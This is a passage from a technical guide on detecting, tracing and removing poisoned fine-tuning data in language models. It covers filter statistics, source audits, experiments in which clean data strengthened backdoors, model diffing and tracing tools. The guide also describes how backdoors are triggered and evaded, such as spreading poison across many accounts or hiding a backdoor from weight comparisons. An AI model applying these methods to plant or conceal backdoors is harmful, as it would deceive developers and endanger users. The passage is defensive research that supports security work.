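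Gradient methods require examples for comparison but no named trait. Li and colleagues (2026) compared each example's gradient with the average gradients of known harmful and known safe examples, layer by layer. Harmful and harmless examples overlapped in the lower layers and were largely separate in the upper ones. Some examples with high quality scores resembled openly harmful ones in the lower and middle layers, which may explain how they weakened safety. Li and colleagues present this as a map of the data and do not report what share of harmful examples a filter based on these gradients would catch.

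The table brings together the results by kind of poison. The first two rows come from data without an attacker.

| Kind of poison | Kind of score | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: harmless fine-tuning data | Five reward models | The highest-scored medical examples gave a safer model than the lowest-scored, but scores often moved the wrong way after reformatting (Li and colleagues (2025)) | Indirect |
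| None: ordinary errors in preference data | Reward gap and internal features | Removing small gaps helped by about 0.25 points over random removal; features helped by over one point (*SAFER*) | Indirect, with one inconsistent result |
| Openly harmful answers | Quality selector | Discarding the lowest 10% removed 70 of 100 (Li and colleagues (2026)) | Direct for selectors, but results vary between them |
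| Openly harmful answers | Moderation model | 87 of 100 flagged (Li and colleagues (2026)) | Direct, from one small set |
| Harmless-looking answers that weaken refusals | Quality selector | Discarding the lowest 10% removed between 2 and 42 of 100 (Li and colleagues (2026)) | Direct for selectors, indirect for reward models |
| Preference pairs with normal-looking images | Reward score and reward gap | At most 8.6% caught at 5% false positives (*The Alignment Illusion*) | Direct, but for images and one attack |
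| On-topic pairs that expose other contributors' questions | LLM judge of quality | 4.1% caught (Furukawa and Oprea) | Direct, for one attack |
| One covert kind of text poison | 11 data-level defences, including LLM judges | None reliably removed it (*Phantom Transfer*) | Direct, for one kind of attack |
| Well-written insecure code or slanted text | Reward score | No test found in a limited search | None |

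## Acting on flagged data and tracing poison after training

Suppose the team runs a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which is better than most published results for well-written poison. In the running example, it flags 225 poisoned pairs and about 2,488 clean ones, and misses 25 poisoned pairs. Reading every flagged pair at two minutes each takes about 90 hours.

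Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged pair is poisoned:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

The odds that a pair is poisoned are 1 to 199 before it is flagged. A flag from this filter multiplies those odds by 18, making them 18 to 199, so 8.3% of flagged pairs are poisoned. If the dataset contained only ten poisoned pairs, about one flagged pair in 280 would be poisoned.

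### Adding a second filter

A second filter with the same error rates could find some of the 25 missed pairs. If the team flags every pair that either filter flags, then

poisoned pairs left = 250 × share the first filter misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the two filters miss pairs independently, the second misses 10% of the 25 poisoned pairs, and two or three remain. If it misses half of them, 12 or 13 remain. If both filters miss the same pairs, all 25 remain and the second filter only adds work. If their false alarms are independent, the two filters together flag about 4,850 clean pairs, and the review takes 170 hours.

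The team could instead review only the pairs that both filters flag. If the filters' errors are independent, this cuts the false alarms to about 124 and the review time to 11 hours, but leaves 47 or 48 poisoned pairs in the data.

Different kinds of filter can miss much of the same poison. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tested four existing filters against eight attacks that plant insecure code in the training data of a code-completion model. The filters were CodeQL (a program that scans code for known flaws), a language model used as a detector, and two clustering methods. In tests on one kind of vulnerability, each filter missed between 47% and 100% of the poison. Even if the filters' misses were independent, using all four together would leave between 19% and 58% of the poison, depending on the attack.

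Before relying on two filters, a team can estimate how much their misses overlap by planting 100 known bad examples in a copy of the dataset and counting how many both miss.

### What to do with flagged pairs

| Choice | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the flagged pairs | The team has plenty of similar data | Loses about 2,488 clean pairs |
| Quarantine them | More evidence is likely, such as a check of the source | Somebody still has to decide later |
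| Have people review them | Flags are few, or reviewers can recognise the defect | 90 hours of work in the example |
| Reduce their weight in training | The suspected problem is ordinary low quality | The poison still trains the model |
| Reject the whole source | Flags cluster in a source that the team can do without | Loses the source's clean pairs and may wrong an honest contributor |

Dropping the flagged pairs removes only 5% of the team's clean data, but false alarms are seldom spread evenly across subjects. If the reward model gives low scores to unfamiliar code, the team could lose half of its clean pairs about a little-used payment library, and the finished model would then be worse at that subject.

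In a quarantine, the team leaves the flagged pairs out of training but keeps them, along with their hashes and the reason for each flag. Any pairs the team later clears should return to the dataset through the normal approval process and get a new signature.

Human reviewers remove only the poison they recognise. If they recognise 80% of the poisoned pairs they read, they will remove 180 and pass 45. With the 25 they never read, 70 poisoned pairs remain in the data. The team can measure the recognition rate by mixing known bad examples into the review queue. For code, a security specialist with a scanner is a better reviewer than a general annotator.

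Reducing a pair's weight means multiplying its loss by a number below 1. With a weight of 0.1, the 225 flagged poisoned pairs together contribute about as much to the total loss as 22.5 full-weight pairs. The 25 unflagged poisoned pairs keep their full weight, which brings the total to about 47.5, almost twice the 25 that would remain after dropping the flagged pairs. Reduced weights make sense for clumsy or doubtful answers but not for suspected attacks.

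### Judging the source

Provenance records let the team count flagged pairs by source. In the running example, 40 contributors supplied about 400 pairs each. At a false positive rate of 5%, an honest contributor should have about 20 flagged pairs. A contributor who wrote all 250 poisoned pairs and 150 clean ones would have about 232.

A flag is much more likely to be correct in that batch, because the odds that a pair is poisoned, before any flag, are 250 to 150 instead of 1 to 199. Multiplying those odds by 18 gives 30 to 1, so about 97% of the flags in the batch are correct, compared with 8.3% in the whole dataset. Rejecting the batch removes all 250 poisoned pairs, including the 25 that the filter missed, and discards only 150 clean pairs.

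Even a poor filter can expose a bad source. A filter that caught only 20% of the poison, at the same false positive rate, would flag about 57 pairs in the attacker's batch. A batch from an honest source would almost never have that many pairs flagged by chance.

An attacker can avoid this by spreading the poison across many accounts. A contributor with ten poisoned pairs would have 28 or 29 flags, and between 3% and 5% of honest contributors would reach that number by chance. Twenty-five accounts with ten poisoned pairs each could go unnoticed unless the team groups accounts by features such as payment details or sign-up date.

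As with drift checks, the team also has to allow for honest contributors who specialise.

Rejecting a source is much harder when the poison came from the public dataset, which supplied about 70% of the pairs before cleaning. The team would first look for a smaller part of the dataset to judge, such as one uploader's pairs or one revision.

### Whether partial removal is enough

The 25 poisoned pairs that the filter missed may still do harm, depending on the attack. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, one filter missed about a tenth of the poison on one dataset, but the backdoors still failed.

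Gao and colleagues report less reassuring cases. Most of their attacks used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, and they measured how often each attack still worked after removing the files that various tracing methods found. In one case, removing 83% of the poisoned files left three or four, and the success rate fell from 65% to 20%. In another, about five files remained, and the rate fell from 57% to 17%. Partial removal clearly weakened these attacks, but a model that writes insecure code for one triggered prompt in five is not safe to release.

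### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data may not neutralise the remaining poison. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data hardly weakened their backdoors. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made a backdoor stronger.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. Another copy, without the instruction, wrote similar lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on these lists and asked it ordinary questions.

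In subliminal learning, models pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Here the effect depended on also training on clean data. After training on 5,000 of the Michael lists alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the Michael lists alone did not reproduce this result, and even 100,000 Michael lists without clean data produced at most 4% German answers.

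Three other experiments followed the same pattern:

- The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples with outdated bird names, again with the name Michael in the prompt. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised the share of answers in the style of the 19th century from 8.1% to 71.9%.
- They also trained it on answers that cheat on a task's grading, under a system prompt that asked for exactly that. At a fixed dataset size, the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt was 6.7% with only the cheating examples and 15.7% when they made up 20% of the data. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%.
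- A small image classifier learned from digits 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the wrong label, 7. Clean digits raised the share of other patched digits that it called 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the training data does not show which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the larger feature, and ordinary questions do not contain that task. Clean lists show the task without German, and this leaves the trigger as the explanation. With nₚ poisoned and n꜀ clean examples, the expected share of the trait that appears on triggered questions is

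L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

The variable q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added.

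The effect requires a trigger that appears in the poisoned data and is absent from the clean data. When the researchers removed all names, the German answers disappeared in each of nine settings. The clean data must also resemble the poisoned data. General instruction data had no effect in the German experiment when it replaced all the clean lists, but it had a weak effect in the cheating experiment. The result also depended on the optimiser, the program that updates the model's parameters. Plain gradient descent did not produce the German backdoor.

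The poison also needed a minimum dose to work. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned lists led to 18% German answers and 400 led to none. The researchers did not test filters, but these figures suggest that a filter that caught 90% of 5,000 poisoned lists would leave 500 and cut German answers from 72% to about 18%. Catching 92% would leave 400 and stop them. The minimum also depended on the number of examples the model processed at once, so 500 is not a safe limit for other datasets.

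These results do not mean that clean data generally helps an attacker. The language experiments used two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the experiments used LoRA. The tests also measured how far a trait spread to questions unlike the training data. On the digits that the researchers had poisoned, the classifier's backdoor almost always worked, with or without clean data. Pairs that openly teach insecure code would probably still teach it however much clean data was mixed in. The experiments matter most for how a team tests suspect data, because it can look harmless when tested alone and still plant a backdoor in the full mix.

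### A trial fine-tune with and without the source

If a team suspects one source, it can fine-tune the model twice, once on the full dataset and once without that source, and compare the results. The findings on dilution suggest keeping all the other data in both runs. Replacing the removed pairs with trusted ones of the same kind also helps, because it keeps the size and mix of tasks the same in both datasets.

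The test prompts should include prompts from the suspect source. If the source planted a backdoor, some of its prompts contain the trigger, even if nobody has identified it. The team can then run a security scanner on the code both models write or compare their refusals.

Random variation between runs can hide a real difference or create a false one. Clarke and colleagues ran two sets of runs with the same 30% share of poison, and found that 58.7% of answers were in German in one set and 36.7% in the other. The team should therefore repeat each run with different random seeds. With 200 test prompts, a rise in vulnerable code from 10% to 20% is unlikely to be due to chance, but a rise from 10% to 12% could easily be.

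Testing 40 contributors one at a time takes 40 extra fine-tunes. If only one contributor is malicious, the team can leave out the data from half of the remaining suspects in each round and find that person in about six rounds. This works only if the planted behaviour is strong enough to measure each time.

### Comparing the tuned model with its base

Model diffing looks for differences between a fine-tuned model and its base and needs neither the training data nor the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several such methods on backdoors they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor made the model bring up whales after a trigger, and another made it comply with harmful requests.

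Their most successful method starts by subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's. It does this for the matrices that write each layer's output:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = the sum of σ × u × vᵀ

Each u is a direction in which the tuned model writes something new, and σ measures the strength of the change. The method keeps the four strongest directions per matrix and estimates each one's effect on the model's final layer. It then ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly these directions promote it. For the whale backdoor, the top-ranked word was related to whales.

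The researchers tested 12 settings, half of them with models trained to hide the backdoor's words on ordinary prompts. In 11 settings, the method ranked a word that named the backdoor in its top ten. For the original whale backdoor, a simpler comparison of output probabilities also ranked a whale word first, but it ranked that word 8,582nd in the version trained to hide the backdoor's words.

The researchers chose the target words in advance and looked up their ranks, so the figure of 11 out of 12 is not a detection rate. An auditor would have to notice a suspicious word in an unlabelled list. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. In that case, the high ranks showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, which ordinary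 safety training also does.

Poison made up 20% to 50% of the training rows in these experiments. In the running example it makes up 0.5%, so the strongest differences would probably reflect the team's legitimate data. Petrowitsch and colleagues list this as a limitation they have not tested.

They also showed that someone who controls the training or the weights can hide a backdoor from either the weight comparison or the output comparison, though no single trick they tried defeated both. An attacker who can only add training pairs lacks that control. But a team can accidentally make the weight comparison ineffective by training only the matrices that take a layer's input, which LoRA allows. The matrices that the method examines then stay unchanged. In a test of this, the highest-ranked whale word fell from rank 1 to rank 261.

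### Auditing one task after another

Some poison has no trigger phrase and acts whenever the model performs a certain task. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for such attacks. The auditor can query both the tuned model and its base model, and has a list of tasks that an attacker might have targeted.

First, both models read the same prompts and the same continuations, and the auditor compares their probabilities for each next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

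D = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m)

KL(p, m) is the sum of p × ln(p / m) over all tokens. The audit averages D for each of 141 tasks and keeps the three with the largest averages.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes these probabilities too, so the audit next collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. It looks for phrases of one to six words that recur in the tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. If one such phrase occurs in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers, the audit reports poisoning.

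The researchers tested the audit on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 108 of Qwen2.5-7B. Each training set had 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. In the table, an attack is successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of the model's answers on the target task.

| Models | Audit named the right task |
|---|---|
| All poisoned Llama models | 56 of 108 |
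| Llama models with a successful attack | 45 of 53 |
| All poisoned Qwen models | 61 of 108 |

The audit also flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept recurring in its answers.

The results depend heavily on the list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. The audit was also less accurate when the clean data covered more tasks. With 20 clean tasks, it identified the right task for eight of 12 models, but with 40 or 100, it did so for at most two. Keeping ten tasks instead of three raised the number back to eight, but generating answers took over three times as much compute.

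The audit suits poison that plants a name or a slogan. It would probably miss poisoned examples of insecure code, which may share no new phrase, particularly if the defect is a missing check.

### Tracing a bad output to its training examples

Sometimes the first sign of poison is a harmful answer that a user reports. CodeTracer, which Gao and colleagues built, starts from such a report and searches the fine-tuning data for the examples that caused the answer. It works in three stages.

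1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the prompt and the bad code. It writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, which the researchers call a fingerprint. The fingerprint includes a general form of the flaw, other ways of writing it and the unsafe code itself.

2. A smaller model turns the unsafe code and every function in the training files into embeddings. Each file gets the similarity score of its closest function, so unrelated code elsewhere in the file does not hide a match. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.

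3. GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The tests of CodeTracer covered eight attacks and three vulnerabilities, such as switching off certificate checks in web requests. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. It took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per reported output. Removing the files it found cut the attacks' success rates, which had ranged from 17% to 89%, to 3% or less. With 8 million clean files instead of 80,000, it still missed at most 2% in the tests with one vulnerability. Two attacks designed to evade it raised the miss rate to 5% at most.

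The researchers report CodeTracer's false positive rate as 0.00, rounded, because it wrongly flagged only 25 to 72 of the 80,000 clean files in each test. But CodeTracer can flag at most the 500 files it keeps, so the rate could not have exceeded about 0.6%. The final stage judged around 480 clean files in most tests and wrongly flagged 5% to 15% of them. For the seven attacks with 20 poisoned files, only 22% to 44% of the flagged files were poisoned.

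Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that the three vulnerabilities are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate means little unless the clean test files include similar code. Some of the wrongly flagged files may contain the same flaw by accident. Removing them would do little harm, but accusing their authors would be unfair. Help Net Security also questions using one model family for two of the three stages. The miss rate stayed at 4% or less when the researchers used other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, but they did not report false alarms file by file for those tests.

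CodeTracer relies on users to report honestly. An attacker could invent a bad output to get someone else's clean files removed, so a person should first try to reproduce the reported output on the deployed model.

The method also looks for training examples that resemble the bad output, so it would find nothing in number lists that teach a model to speak German. Influence functions don't need this resemblance, but they require gradients for every training example. Nobody has reported tests of CodeTracer on slanted text.

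### Recovery

Once the team has confirmed that a model is poisoned, it can recover in four steps.

1. Contain the damage and keep the evidence. The team withdraws the model or goes back to an earlier version that it has tested for the same behaviour. It saves the poisoned dataset, the model and the reported outputs, because later tracing needs all three.

2. Remove the poison. The team removes the examples it has traced and looks up their source. If they came from one contributor, it should quarantine everything else from that person, since tracing may have missed some pairs. Lineage records show which other models used the same data, including any reward model or any model trained on the poisoned model's answers. The team also withdraws the old manifest, so that nobody can load the poisoned version with a valid signature.

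3. Retrain from a clean version. The team starts again from the base model, or from a checkpoint saved before the bad source entered the data. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data is quicker but less reliable. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors survived standard safety training. If the backdoor was already in the base model, the team needs a different base model.

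4. Retest the new model. The tests should include the reported prompt, reworded versions of it and prompts from the removed source, along with the usual tests of quality and refusals. If a model still misbehaved on 1% of such prompts, 300 independent tests would have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. The old model should take the same tests, because a test that does not expose the known backdoor there cannot show that the new model is free of it.
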